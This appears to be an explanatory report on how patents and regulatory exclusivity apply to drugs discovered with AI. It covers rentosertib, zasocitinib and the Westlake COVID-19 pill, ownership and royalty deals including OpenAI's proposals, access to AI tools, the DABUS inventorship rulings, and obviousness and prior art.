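# Patents on AI-Discovered Drugs: Access to Cures and the Options for Reform

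## What protects a new drug from competition, and what counts as an AI-discovered drug?

A patent gives its owner the right to stop anyone else from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from filing. Drug companies have long relied on that right to recover the cost of research. Many now use artificial intelligence to choose which protein a drug should target, or to design the molecule that targets it, and they patent the results as they would any others. This raises the question of whether a company whose AI finds a cure can decide who gets it and at what price.

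For some years, nobody else may sell a copy of a new drug, so the company mostly decides where to launch it and what to charge. Health systems and insurers can bargain or refuse to pay, and governments have some powers to override a patent, but buyers ordinarily have only one seller. How long this lasts depends on patent law and, separately, on drug approval law. Legislators wrote most of these laws before AI could design a molecule.

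### From target to generic

Work on a small-molecule drug, the kind that usually comes as a pill, begins with a target, most often a protein whose activity drives the disease. Chemists look for a molecule that binds to the target, then alter it until it is potent, selective and stable enough to give to a person. Once they have a family of compounds worth protecting, their company promptly files for a patent, because a rival could defeat its claim by filing or publishing first.

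The most valuable patent is the compound patent, which covers the molecule itself and so blocks every copy, regardless of the tablet's form or the disease it treats. Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed company that uses generative AI to design drugs, has one for rentosertib, its treatment for a lung-scarring disease. According to the law firm Steptoe, that patent claims a group of related compounds, including rentosertib, and a second patent claims methods of using a similar group to inhibit a kinase, a type of signalling protein. Companies commonly add later patents on tablets, doses and new uses, which tend to give weaker protection but expire later.

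Animal tests follow, and then three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people over several months. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients and can take two years. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. AIAIAI.FYI's *Drugs discovered or designed with AI, tracked in the clinic* (2026), which takes these figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reports that about 70% of drugs move on after Phase 1, 33% after Phase 2 and 25–30% after Phase 3. At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human testing get through all three phases. The company then submits its evidence to a regulator, which must approve the drug before the company can sell it.

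The patent clock runs through all of this. The timeline below follows an invented drug that takes ten years from filing to approval.

| Years after filing | What happens | Patent term left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | Chemists choose the target and find the molecule | The clock has not started |
| 0 | The company files the compound patent | 20 years |
| 0–2 | Animal tests | 18 years |
| 2–3 | Phase 1 | 17 years |
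| 3–5 | Phase 2 | 15 years |
| 5–9 | Phase 3 | 11 years |
| 9–10 | Regulators review and approve the drug | 10 years |
| 20 | The original term ends | None |
| 24 | The extended US patent ends | |
| 25 | The extended European protection ends | |

Both jurisdictions give back some of the lost time, as the last two rows show. In the United States, the owner of a newly approved drug can extend one patent by half the time spent in human trials plus all the time the FDA spent on its review. Only time after the patent office grants the patent counts, the extension cannot exceed five years, and the extended patent cannot run more than 14 years past approval. If the office grants this patent in year 3, the remaining six years of trials add three years and the review adds one, so the patent runs to year 24. The European version, called a supplementary protection certificate, lasts for the time between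 filing and the first European approval minus five years, up to a maximum of five. Here the gap is ten years, so the certificate adds five and protection ends in year 25.

Time saved before the filing therefore adds nothing to the years of protected sales, because the drug arrives sooner but its patent also expires sooner. Time saved after the filing, in animal tests or in trials, does add to those years, at least until the caps on patent extension apply. Most of the time savings that AI companies claim come early in the process, although some come after the first filing, since chemists often keep improving a compound after the application is submitted.

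A generic maker doesn't have to repeat the originator's trials. It shows, usually in a small study of volunteers, that its tablet delivers the same ingredient into the blood at nearly the same rate and in nearly the same amount, and it relies on the originator's evidence for everything else. It also doesn't have to wait for every patent to expire. In the United States, it can declare that a listed patent is invalid or that its copy does not infringe. If the patent owner sues within 45 days, the FDA generally has to hold off approving the copy for 30 months, or longer for a drug still in its first years on the market, unless a court rules sooner. The first challenger can earn 180 days in which the FDA approves no other challenger's generic. For the invented drug, a generic maker that filed its challenge in year 14 and won could be selling by year 17 or 18, well before year 24.

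A compound patent does not stop a different molecule aimed at the same target. Bristol Myers Squibb has sold Sotyktu, a psoriasis pill that blocks the protein TYK2, since 2022. Takeda's zasocitinib also blocks TYK2, and Sotyktu's patent does not prevent its sale as long as it falls outside the patent's claims. Such rivals can put some pressure on prices years before any generic appears, though each maker still has exclusive rights to its own pill.

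### Protection without a patent

Regulatory exclusivity is the second layer. It comes from drug law, begins at approval and does not depend on any patent. In its commonest form it stops regulators from accepting or approving a copy that leans on the originator's trial data. The main periods are these:

| Kind of drug | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| New small molecule | 5 years before a generic maker can apply, or 4 if it challenges a patent | 8 years before a generic maker can apply, 10 before it can sell |
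| New biologic (a drug made in living cells, such as an antibody) | 12 years before a biosimilar, its near-copy, can win approval | The same 8 and 10 years |
| Drug for a rare disease | 7 years for that disease | 10 years for that disease |
| Important new use of the drug | 3 years, for the new use only | 1 further year for the whole drug, if the company wins the new use within the first 8 |

EU legislators have been revising the European periods, so drugs that reach the market later may face different ones.

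For the invented drug, the basic American exclusivity would end in year 15 and the European in year 20, both before the extended patents expire, so exclusivity is a backstop. It becomes the main protection when development has used up most of the patent's term, when a court strikes the patent down, or when there was never a compound patent. Colchicine, a very old gout remedy, could no longer be patented as a molecule when a company ran new trials of it. The FDA approved the company's version in 2009, which brought three years of exclusivity for acute gout and seven for a rare inherited fever. The FDA then ordered unapproved versions off the market.

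Under ordinary exclusivity, a competitor that paid for its own full set of trials could apply for approval at any time, though few would spend the money to sell an identical pill. Rare-disease exclusivity is stricter because it bars approval of the same drug for the same disease even with new trial data, unless the competitor's product is clinically better.

The FDA gave rentosertib, a drug that AI helped to make, orphan designation, its status for rare-disease drugs, in February 2023, according to the trade magazine Respiratory Therapy. If the FDA approved the drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, and a court then threw out both of Insilico's patents, the company would still face no copies for that disease for seven years after approval. Generic makers could not apply to sell the drug for any use for the first five. Losing a dispute over whether AI output deserves a patent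 would therefore shorten the company's hold on the drug without ending it.

### Where AI comes in, and why people dispute the label

AI can help at nearly every step before approval, and rentosertib is the case where it did the most. To find a target, Insilico's PandaOmics software combined data from scarred tissue with analysis of biological networks, the scientific literature and patents. It ranked a protein called TNIK highest among the kinases. A second system, Chemistry42, then ran 30 generative models in parallel to propose structures for the molecule, according to Steptoe's account of the scientists' own paper. People picked the pocket on the protein where the molecule should bind, added a chemical requirement to narrow the output, and decided which candidates to synthesise and test. Getting from the target to a candidate ready for animal safety studies took about 18 months.

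Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that its projects took an average of 12 to 18 months to reach that stage, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods, and that only 60 to 200 molecules were synthesised and tested per programme. These are the company's own figures. It also used AI to decide which disease to pursue first and to predict trial outcomes. Of the four uses, this is the least visible and the hardest to check from outside.

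Researchers at Westlake University in Hangzhou used AI differently, to search a library of existing molecules. They wanted a COVID-19 pill that would inhibit the protease the virus needs to copy itself, a target other drug makers were already pursuing. Liu (2026) reported in *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市*, for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that the library held 49 billion compounds, each identified by a DNA tag. AI models helped set the conditions of the screen, which left a little over 100 promising compounds. Making and testing all of them would have been slow, so the team trained a model on the target and had it choose nine. Six strongly inhibited the protease. The team spent two more years optimising, and the results of each round of experiments went into the model that guided the next.

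No regulator or professional body has set a threshold for calling a drug AI-discovered, and the candidates differ widely in what the software did. Zasocitinib is an awkward case because it is the closest to American approval and so the most likely to be called the first AI-discovered drug. Nimbus Therapeutics, the biotech company that found it, assessed more than 13,000 compounds using machine learning and physics-based simulations of how molecules bind. The target was already well known, and Nimbus identified the compound in 2020. AIAIAI.FYI quotes the company's head of research, Peter Tummino, as saying that AI-discovered is "not the term I would use". Computational chemists were running similar simulations long before the present wave of AI, and a definition loose enough to include zasocitinib would probably include some older drugs too.

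A workable definition of an AI-discovered drug is one whose target or molecule researchers found or designed largely with AI. Rentosertib qualifies on both. The Westlake pill arguably qualifies on its molecule, though its makers call it AI-assisted, which seems more accurate. Zasocitinib is borderline. This looseness does little harm in a news story, but it would matter a great deal in a law that gave AI-discovered drugs shorter patents or special duties, because a company could describe the same laboratory work in whichever way suited it.

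### The leading candidates in December 2026

The FDA has not yet fully approved any drug that meets the definition. The nearest decision is on zasocitinib, for moderate-to-severe plaque psoriasis. *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (pharmaphorum, 2026) gives an expected date of mid-March 2027, while AIAIAI.FYI, which links to Takeda's announcement, gives only the first quarter. The mid-March date fits the FDA's usual six-month priority review, counted from September, when it accepted the application.

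The evidence behind zasocitinib is strong. According to AIAIAI.FYI, about 70% of patients on the drug in its two main trials had clear or nearly clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12% on placebo. Takeda, which now owns the drug, also tested it directly against Sotyktu, and pharmaphorum reports that 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14% on Sotyktu. Some analysts think annual sales could reach $5 billion if regulators approve it for further diseases. If Nimbus filed its compound patent in or near 2020, approval in March 2027 would leave Takeda about 13 years of the original patent term, before any extension.

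Rentosertib is well behind. Insilico announced its Phase 3 trial in July 2026, and the first patient received a dose in September. In the trial, 320 patients at 47 centres in China are due to take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results, and one lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if all goes well.

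The drug got this far because of a 12-week Phase 2a trial in 71 patients, which met its main goal, on safety. Patients on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out by force after a full breath, while those on placebo lost 20.3. The patients were split over four arms, so each group was small. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives the placebo group's 95% confidence interval as a loss of 116.1 millilitres to a gain of 75.6, so the trial could not establish whether patients on placebo were getting worse. The investigators called for larger and longer trials with patients from around the world. The new trial is larger and longer, but its centres are all in China, and the FDA may want evidence from elsewhere before it approves the drug for Americans.

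A third candidate in Phase 3 is GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma from the American company Generate Biomedicines, which says it optimised the antibody with AI. The company plans to enrol 786 people in each of two trials, with main results due in late 2028 or early 2029. As a biologic, GB-0895 would get 12 years of exclusivity in the United States, which could outlast its patents.

China's regulator has approved a drug developed with the help of AI before the FDA has. In 2026 it gave the Westlake pill conditional approval for adults with mild to moderate COVID-19. Conditional approval generally lets a company sell a drug while it gathers further evidence. *Primer fármaco innovador de China desarrollado con ayuda de la IA* (2026), on a Chinese state news portal, puts the time from first discovery to the end of clinical trials at three and a half years. Trials can be much shorter for infections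 that last days than for lung scarring. A drug developed at that pace would reach the market with about 16 years of its patent left.

Other candidates have dropped out of development. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the treatment never got past an early-stage trial (Bilodeau, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, 2026).

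## Who would own a cure found with AI?

Several organisations usually contribute to a drug before anyone can sell it, and AI has added more. The company that owns the compound patent, or holds an exclusive licence to it, controls the drug. The others normally have, at most, a claim to some of the money.

| Possible claimant | What it contributes | What it usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| Drug company | Money for trials, manufacturing and sales | The compound patent, or an exclusive licence to it |
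| AI drug-discovery firm | The molecule, and sometimes the target | Fees, shares and a cut of later income, or the patent if it develops the drug itself |
| Supplier of a general AI model | A tool that the scientists use | Subscription or usage fees |
| Owner of training data | Measurements that the model learned from | A fee, use of the model, or nothing |
| University or state | The underlying science | Licence income if it holds a patent, and sometimes rights that come with public funding |

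A patent initially belongs to the human inventors, since the law does not recognize an AI system as an inventor, and their employment contracts ordinarily transfer it to their employer. If chemists from two companies invent a molecule together, both companies own the patent by default. In the United States, either company could then make the drug or license it to a third without the other's consent, so neither alone could promise a buyer exclusivity. Few companies would pay for trials on those terms, so collaborators settle ownership by contract before the work begins.

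### How contracts divide a discovery

Contracts usually give the molecule to whoever pays to develop it. Henderson (2026) explains in *Data sharing and IP in AI drug discovery* that a drug company needs to know that the AI firm whose tools found the molecule has no separate claim to it.

Schrödinger makes software that simulates how molecules bind to proteins, and it also designs drugs for partners. Most of these partners fully own and control the resulting programmes, according to the company's annual report for 2025 (Schrödinger, 2026). In return, Schrödinger may receive research funding, shares in the partner, milestone payments (lump sums due when the drug reaches agreed stages) and a royalty, which is a percentage of sales, usually below 10% in these contracts.

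Large drug companies agree to larger payments. Novartis paid Schrödinger $150 million upfront in January 2025 and could owe up to $2.27 billion in milestones, of which $1.38 billion depends on commercial results. It would also pay a royalty that starts in the mid-single digits and rises to just over 10%.

Headline figures like these describe the best case. Bristol Myers Squibb paid Schrödinger $55 million upfront in 2020 for work on five targets, and the companies later added a sixth. Bristol has since dropped all but one. Schrödinger has recorded $32 million in milestone revenue from the deal so far, and the remaining target could in theory bring $482 million. One of the abandoned molecules, a cancer drug candidate, went back to Schrödinger under the contract. Schrödinger does not plan to test it alone and is looking for a new partner.

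Drug companies can also license the software and do the design work themselves. All of the 20 largest did so in 2025, when software brought in $199.5 million of Schrödinger's $255.9 million in revenue. Schrödinger has long designed drugs for other companies, but it currently earns far more from software fees than from shares in the discoveries.

Owners of training data tend to have weaker claims. Many of the best-known models were trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that anyone can use for free, so the scientists who deposited the structures have no claim on a drug. Companies with private data often bargain for something other than a share of the drug. In MELLODDY, an EU-funded project that ended in 2022, ten drug companies trained a shared model on 2.6 billion of their own measurements without showing them to one another. Henderson reports that all ten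 ended up with better models. Disputes are more likely over the model itself. If a model trained on one company's data is then improved in a second company's project, both companies may claim the improvement, even when nobody disputes who owns the molecule.

### Zasocitinib, from Nimbus to Takeda

Zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill now before the FDA, is a useful example because the companies have published most of the sums involved. Nimbus Therapeutics began in the spring of 2009. LifeSciVC's *Takeda Acquires Nimbus’ Tyk2 Autoimmune Program* (2022), written by one of Nimbus's two founders, names Ramy Farid of Schrödinger as the other. Schrödinger worked with Nimbus from the start and held shares in it.

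Nimbus kept the programme in a subsidiary, Nimbus Lakshmi, whose business Takeda (2022) listed as "holding intellectual properties". Takeda agreed in December 2022 to buy the subsidiary, and with it the rights to the drug, for $4 billion upfront. It will owe another $1 billion if annual sales reach $4 billion, and $1 billion more if they reach $5 billion.

When the sale closed, Schrödinger (2023) put its stake in Nimbus at 3.8%. It received $147.2 million that year, a little under 4% of Takeda's upfront payment. It also owns 5.3% of the entity that will collect any later payments, so the two milestones would bring it about $106 million. MarketBeat, summarising the company's February 2026 earnings call, puts this at up to roughly $100 million. Schrödinger, whose software helped to find the drug, would therefore receive at most about $250 million of the $6 billion price, and Nimbus's other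 shareholders would get nearly all the rest.

The milestone payments may never come due. Sotyktu, a rival pill that blocks the same protein, had sales of $291 million in 2025, according to pharmaphorum. Zasocitinib's annual sales would have to be nearly 14 times that to trigger the first payment.

Takeda now decides what the drug will cost. It has to recover the $4 billion it paid as well as its spending on trials, but it would want to charge the same price if it had found the molecule itself for a tenth of the money. It was willing to pay $4 billion because it expected to charge a high price under the patent.

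### OpenAI's idea of a share in drug sales

Nimbus had its compound by 2020, before general AI models were of much use to chemists. Companies starting drug projects now often use these models, and in early 2026 OpenAI raised the possibility of asking customers for more than a fee.

On 18 January 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery, licensing and "outcome-based pricing" would let the company share in the value created. She said on the company's podcast that month that if a customer used OpenAI's technology to make a breakthrough and the drug took off, "we get a licensed portion of all its sales" (*OpenAI's finance chief just dropped some hints*). At Davos, according to The Information, she suggested that OpenAI could take a "license to the drug that is discovered".

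Legally, a portion of sales is a debt that the drug's owner pays, while a licence to the drug could give OpenAI rights in the patent itself, perhaps including a say in who else may make the drug. The Information took her to mean a share of the profits, which is the more natural reading, but only a contract could settle the terms.

Many people took Friar's remarks to mean that OpenAI would claim a share of whatever anyone found with ChatGPT. Kevin Weil of OpenAI then explained that she had been referring to interest from large organisations. The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries* quotes him as saying "that's not something we're doing today" and reports that any future arrangement would be negotiated separately with a company and would not affect individual users.

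Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, returned to the idea on 3 February. He said OpenAI might cover a drug company's AI costs and then "get some royalty" on what the company discovered, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). He, too, said that no such partnerships existed. Under this arrangement OpenAI would lose its money if the project failed, as an investor would, whereas a customer paying both the full price for the model and a royalty would carry most of the risk itself.

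Outsiders cannot tell from the deals since then whether any drug company has agreed to give up a share of sales. In April, OpenAI announced a partnership with Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Wegovy, after earlier ones with Moderna, Sanofi and Formation Bio. *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development*, in The Daily Upside, reports that neither company replied when asked whether the partnership included a share of sales.

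The standard terms for business customers are much clearer. OpenAI and Anthropic both assign to the customer whatever rights they have in a model's output, and Google does not claim ownership of what its Gemini models generate. A negotiated contract can override these terms, so Novo's may be different. The standard terms also don't guarantee that an output is unique. Two companies that give the same model the same target might get nearly the same molecule, and the first to file would probably get the patent.

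### Would a supplier's royalty raise the price?

A royalty would mostly divide the profit rather than raise the price, at least for a pill sold in a rich country. A company with no direct competitor already charges the price that earns it the most. If it could charge 5% more without losing too many sales, it would already be doing so without the royalty.

Suppose a year's supply of a drug costs $500 to make, and demand falls in a straight line until nobody buys at $20,000. The most profitable price is halfway between, at $10,250. If the company owes its supplier a 5% royalty on sales, it keeps 95 cents of each dollar, so it needs $526 in sales to cover the $500 production cost. The most profitable price then rises by $13 to $10,263, and the supplier collects about $513 a patient. For a treatment that costs $8,000 to make, the same royalty would add $210 to a price of $14,000.

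The result depends on how buyers behave. If a 1% price rise reduced the company's sales by the same percentage at every price, the company would pass on the whole royalty. That seems unlikely for drugs, since insurers and health systems resist more as prices rise. A health system that pays according to a drug's medical benefit has no reason to pay more because the seller owes a royalty.

A royalty could hurt patients in a poor country where the company, or a generic maker with its permission, sells the drug at close to cost. These sales leave almost no profit to divide, so the royalty would be added to the price unless the AI supplier waived it. If the supplier held rights in the patent as well as a claim to royalties, a generic maker might also need its consent.

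The other is a drug for a small market. Royalties are a share of sales, not profits, so a company that owes 3% to a university, 8% to an AI firm and 5% to a model supplier gives up 16% of the drug's revenue before covering its own costs. A drug that would have barely covered its costs might no longer be worth developing. Contracts often limit this by lowering one royalty when the company owes others, and Schrödinger's agreements with Novartis and Bristol both provide for certain royalty reductions.

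Drug companies already make similar promises to investors through synthetic royalties, in which a company raises cash by selling a percentage of its drug's future sales and the investor gets no share of the patent. Covington's *Synthetic Royalty and Drug Development Financing Study 2019-2025* (2026) finds that once a drug has finished its trials, investors usually receive a plain percentage of sales, without extra success payments. An AI supplier that let a company use its models for free in return for a royalty would be making a similar deal at a much earlier and riskier stage.

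### Who can use the best discovery tools

Control of the tools is a more serious worry, because it affects how many companies can compete to treat a disease. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is an example of how access can narrow. The company released the second version's code under a licence that allows commercial use, along with more than 200 million predicted structures that anyone may use.

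AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to drug-like molecules, so it is much more useful for designing drugs. At first, outside scientists could use it only through a website that limited what they could submit. DeepMind published the code that November, but it gives the trained model only to academics who apply, for non-commercial work. Its terms also forbid using the predictions to train a competing model. A university chemist can therefore study a target with AlphaFold 3 but can't use it on a project for a drug company.

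Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, helped to build AlphaFold 3 and designs drugs for itself and its partners, using later models that it does not release. In January 2024, Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay it a combined $82.5 million upfront, with nearly $3 billion more in possible milestone payments. Isomorphic has an ordinary commercial reason to keep its models closed, since a rival with the same tools could pursue the same drug targets.

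Within months of AlphaFold 3's publication, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, a model of similar design and accuracy that companies may use freely. The newer closed models may be harder to copy if their advantage comes from private laboratory data, which academic teams cannot download.

Drug companies have plenty of choice among suppliers that sell access to AI, and a company with two suppliers can refuse to pay either one a royalty. Chai Discovery, a start-up backed by OpenAI, has no drugs of its own and sells only its models for designing antibodies. It signed six drug companies in nine months, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI孵化的AI制药独角兽，9个月征服6家跨国药企，捅破行业天花板* (2026). GSK, one of the six, first did a trial run in which it chose the targets and tested Chai's designs in its own laboratories. Novo adopted Anthropic's Claude Science five months after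 its deal with OpenAI, according to *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* (Jensen, 2026).

That bargaining position could weaken. Armstrong argues in *OpenAI's real IP play* that businesses should worry less about who owns their prompts and more about becoming dependent on the supplier. In October 2026 OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, whose platform coordinates drug development, to combine it with Rosalind, OpenAI's range of life sciences models. A drug company that ran its research and trial planning through one supplier would find it costly to leave, and the supplier could then ask for better terms.

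Smaller laboratories have less choice. OpenAI opened the first Rosalind model in April only to approved organisations, among them Amgen and Moderna. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* reports that the limits were meant to reduce misuse, since models with biological capabilities could help someone design a pathogen. The limits are defensible, but they let the supplier decide who is a legitimate researcher. Qualified American university laboratories can now get up to 30 free accounts for as long as a year, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI Acquires Orchestra Bio, a Software Startup Backed by Roughly $20 Million* (2026). Drug projects take much longer than a year, and laboratories in poorer countries don't qualify. OpenAI's own policy paper, *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026), calls for universities and non-profit institutions to have sustained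 access to advanced AI, but its proposals don't mention patents, royalties or drug prices.

If only a few companies had the best tools, patients could pay more even if no supplier took a royalty, because fewer companies could design competing drugs like zasocitinib, a rival to Sotyktu. Exclusive contracts can have a similar effect on a small scale. Schrödinger, for example, generally agrees to design drugs for a given target for only one partner.

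A government can override a drug patent to let a generic maker copy the pill, but that does not give anyone access to an AI model that runs on its owner's servers. Public money can pay for open alternatives. OpenADMET, which has funding from the US health research agency ARPA-H and the Gates Foundation, publishes data and models that help predict whether the body will absorb a molecule safely. It released its first public model in 2026.

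## Can a drug designed by AI be patented?

A company can usually patent a drug that AI helped to design if people contributed enough to inventing it. No court has decided how much is enough. The molecule must also be new and not obvious to a skilled chemist, and those tests may become harder to pass as AI improves.

### The human inventor

Stephen Thaler, who develops AI systems, wanted to show that a machine could be an inventor. He filed patent applications in several countries that named his system DABUS as the only inventor of a food container and an emergency light. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) rejected the US applications in 2020. In 2022, the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, also ruled against him in *Thaler v. Vidal*. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the court followed Supreme Court precedent in reading that word to mean a human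 being.

A board of appeal at the European Patent Office had reached the same result in December 2021, and the UK Supreme Court did so in December 2023. The British judges added that owning DABUS did not entitle Thaler to patents on what it produced. South Africa granted him a patent, but its patent office did not check whether inventions were new or inventive.

Thaler's case was unusual because he insisted that no person had made the inventions. The Federal Circuit said it was not deciding whether inventions people make with AI's help can be patented. The British judges thought the result might well have been different if Thaler had called himself the inventor and DABUS his tool. Drug companies treat AI as a tool and name their scientists as the inventors.

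The United States is the main place where a generic maker can challenge a patent over a mistake about inventors, because a court there can strike down a patent that names the wrong people. The European Patent Office does not check whether the person named was the inventor. In Britain, only someone with a better right to a patent can have it revoked for belonging to the wrong owner, and a generic maker would not have that right.

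### Two versions of the American test

American courts base inventorship on conception, which they define as forming in the mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or a research plan is not enough. The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) borrowed a test that courts had developed for disputes between human co-inventors. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew the 2024 guidance.

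| Issue | February 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One person working with AI | Must contribute significantly to every claim | Must meet the ordinary test of conception |
| Several people working with AI | Each must contribute significantly to at least one claim, and every claim needs a human contributor | The usual rules for co-inventors apply, and AI makes no difference |
| Asking AI to solve a problem | Not enough alone, though a carefully built prompt might be | No special rule |
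| Recognising that an AI output is useful | Not necessarily enough | No special rule |

Patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the change to a new administration, since both versions rest on the same court decisions. They expect examiners to be more willing to grant patents, but neither version binds a court.

The newer test, read literally, could be harder to meet. Under the 2024 test, a chemist who contributed significantly to a claim could qualify as an inventor even if AI supplied the rest. Now a chemist working alone must have known every element of the claimed invention clearly enough that making it required only ordinary skill. The dispute is over what "known" means. A chemist who reads a structure off a screen then has the complete idea in mind, and the USPTO compares AI to laboratory equipment and research databases, which inventors may use freely. But courts have held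 that a person who learns of a complete invention from someone else is not its inventor, however well that person understands it. They have not had to decide whether the same rule applies when the source is software.

Examiners will seldom have to decide who invented an AI-designed drug, because the USPTO presumes that an application names the right inventors. The question is more likely to come up years later, when a generic maker tries to invalidate a valuable patent, which would require clear and convincing evidence.

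### Conceiving a molecule

For a chemical compound, conception requires both the structure and a workable way to make it. Three patent specialists use this rule to separate two kinds of AI in Bloomberg Government's *How Do You Characterize AI's Contributions in Drug Discovery?* (2026). Chemists who use predictive models to forecast how a molecule will behave often already have its structure. With a generative model, they may start with only a list of desired properties, which is a goal rather than an invention. The specialists add that the person running a generative model may count as a co-inventor. If that person works for another company and is left off the patent, that company could claim to co-own it.

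Drug companies tend to benefit from having to find a way to make the molecule. Sequeira and Tsang explain in *Emerging Legal Terrain* that when a compound is hard to synthesise, courts may treat its conception as incomplete until somebody has made it. A chemist who works out the synthesis can then be an inventor even if AI produced the structure.

The two lawyers consider antibodies and peptides riskier. These are chains of amino acids, and scientists often send the sequence to a supplier, which makes a sample. If nobody altered the sequence after AI generated it, a court might find that the remaining human work was not inventive. AI is also especially useful for these drugs, because varying only ten positions in a chain allows about ten trillion versions. Losing a patent would matter less for antibodies, which get 12 years of regulatory exclusivity in the United States.

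### Rentosertib's patents

Rentosertib, Insilico's lung drug, is the best case for testing these rules because the company has published so much about its discovery. Software ranked the target and generated the structures, while people picked the binding pocket and decided which compounds to make. The patents name only people as inventors, as the law requires.

Steptoe describes how a challenger might attack the patents on rentosertib. Insilico's scientists wrote that Chemistry42 generated a set of compounds and that rentosertib showed the most desirable properties among them. A generic maker could argue that AI conceived the molecule and that the named inventors only recognised it. The owner of an American patent can normally correct a mistaken list of inventors, but here there might be no human to add. In April 2026, the Federal Circuit held in *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* that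 a patent with the wrong inventors is invalid if the owner cannot correct it.

Insilico has a reasonable answer. Its general counsel, Joanna Wang, has written that the platform returned a varied set of candidates and that choosing among them took significant human expertise. The company also documents what each named inventor contributed. *Insilico Medicine*, a post on the patent-law blog IPKat, identifies an American patent beyond the two Steptoe discusses. One of its claims appears to cover rentosertib itself, and the patent includes a detailed procedure for making the drug. If Insilico's chemists worked out that procedure, they have a good case that they completed the conception.

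A patent claim to a whole family of compounds is safer than a claim to one molecule. Sequeira and Tsang explain that a human chemist who designed one member of a family can support a claim to the family, but not necessarily a separate claim to a member that AI designed. A copy of rentosertib would infringe both kinds of claim, so a generic maker would have to defeat both.

Arti Rai, a patent scholar at Duke University, thinks the two-page account of the method in Insilico's scientific paper makes the human contribution clear enough, though she was writing before the USPTO replaced its 2024 guidance (*The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges*). The patents will probably survive a challenge of this kind. A company's patents would be at greater risk if it also left the planning of the synthesis to AI and had robots do the laboratory work. Its easiest protection would be to have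 chemists alter the molecule before filing, although a change made for legal reasons might not improve the drug.

### If every chemist has a strong AI

A patent that names the proper inventors is still invalid if the invention was obvious. The test is whether a hypothetical person of ordinary skill who knows all the prior art would readily have arrived at the same thing. To show that a drug was obvious, a challenger typically starts from a known compound, explains why a chemist would have altered it in a particular way, and shows that the chemist would reasonably have expected success.

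This imaginary chemist has the ordinary tools of the trade, which will include a strong AI model once most chemists use one. A molecule that would once have taken insight to design may then be one that anybody could have got from the model. The model also makes it easier to find relevant prior art in distant fields.

Better predictions raise the expectation of success, and Rai points out that success only requires a compound that a chemist can make and that has at least one use. A challenger therefore would not need to show that AI could have predicted a clinical trial's result. Most of the molecules that the Westlake team's model chose for its COVID-19 pill worked well in the laboratory. If any chemist could get results like that from a public model, a court might well find that the chemist would have expected the molecules to work.

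That has not happened yet, partly because obviousness is judged only against tools and information available to the field. A company's unpublished data and private models do not make its own inventions obvious. Rai argues that obviousness should not become a critical problem until general-purpose models give scientifically reliable answers to general questions. But this way of judging obviousness favours companies with closed models. Isomorphic could patent a molecule that its private system found, while a similar molecule that another company found with a free model might be judged obvious.

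Proving the point in court would also be difficult. American courts judge obviousness as of the filing date, so a challenger would need to show what the models of that time could do. A newer model's suggestions would prove little, because its training data may include the patent itself. American law also forbids refusing a patent because of how the invention was made, so using AI does not in itself count against an applicant. Using AI might even help, according to IPKat, if the company can show that it found an unexpected benefit.

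### Machine-made prior art

A company cannot patent a compound that someone has already disclosed. Rai explains that a single entry in a long list of structures can count as disclosure, even if nobody ever made the compound or knew what it might do. The USPTO presumes that a skilled person could make it. With AI, a company can produce such lists at almost no cost, and it might publish them just to stop rivals from patenting the compounds.

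Random lists of molecules are unlikely to do much harm. There are an estimated 10³³ to 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules, so a list of a trillion would contain at most one in every 10²¹. The serious risk is lists that a good model generates for one disease target, because these would contain many of the molecules that other companies would want to develop. A challenger could also use a listed molecule similar to a drug as the starting point for an argument that the drug was obvious.

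AI-generated text can cause similar trouble. Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which researchers asked two patent-drafting tools and ChatGPT-4o to explain how to build fluid dynamics technologies that do not yet exist. None of the tools produced a workable method, but the results looked credible and were often good enough to pass examiners' current scrutiny. An inventor who later solved the problem could lose a patent because of an earlier document that did not solve it. The experiment used only four technologies, two of them hypothetical, and none was a drug.

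In 2024 the USPTO asked the public whether AI-generated disclosures that no human has reviewed should get the usual presumption. Rai would go further and ignore any disclosure, from a person or a machine, that does not identify a specific and scientifically plausible use. That seems a sensible rule for drugs, because a chemical structure alone does not help patients.

### What drug patents leave out

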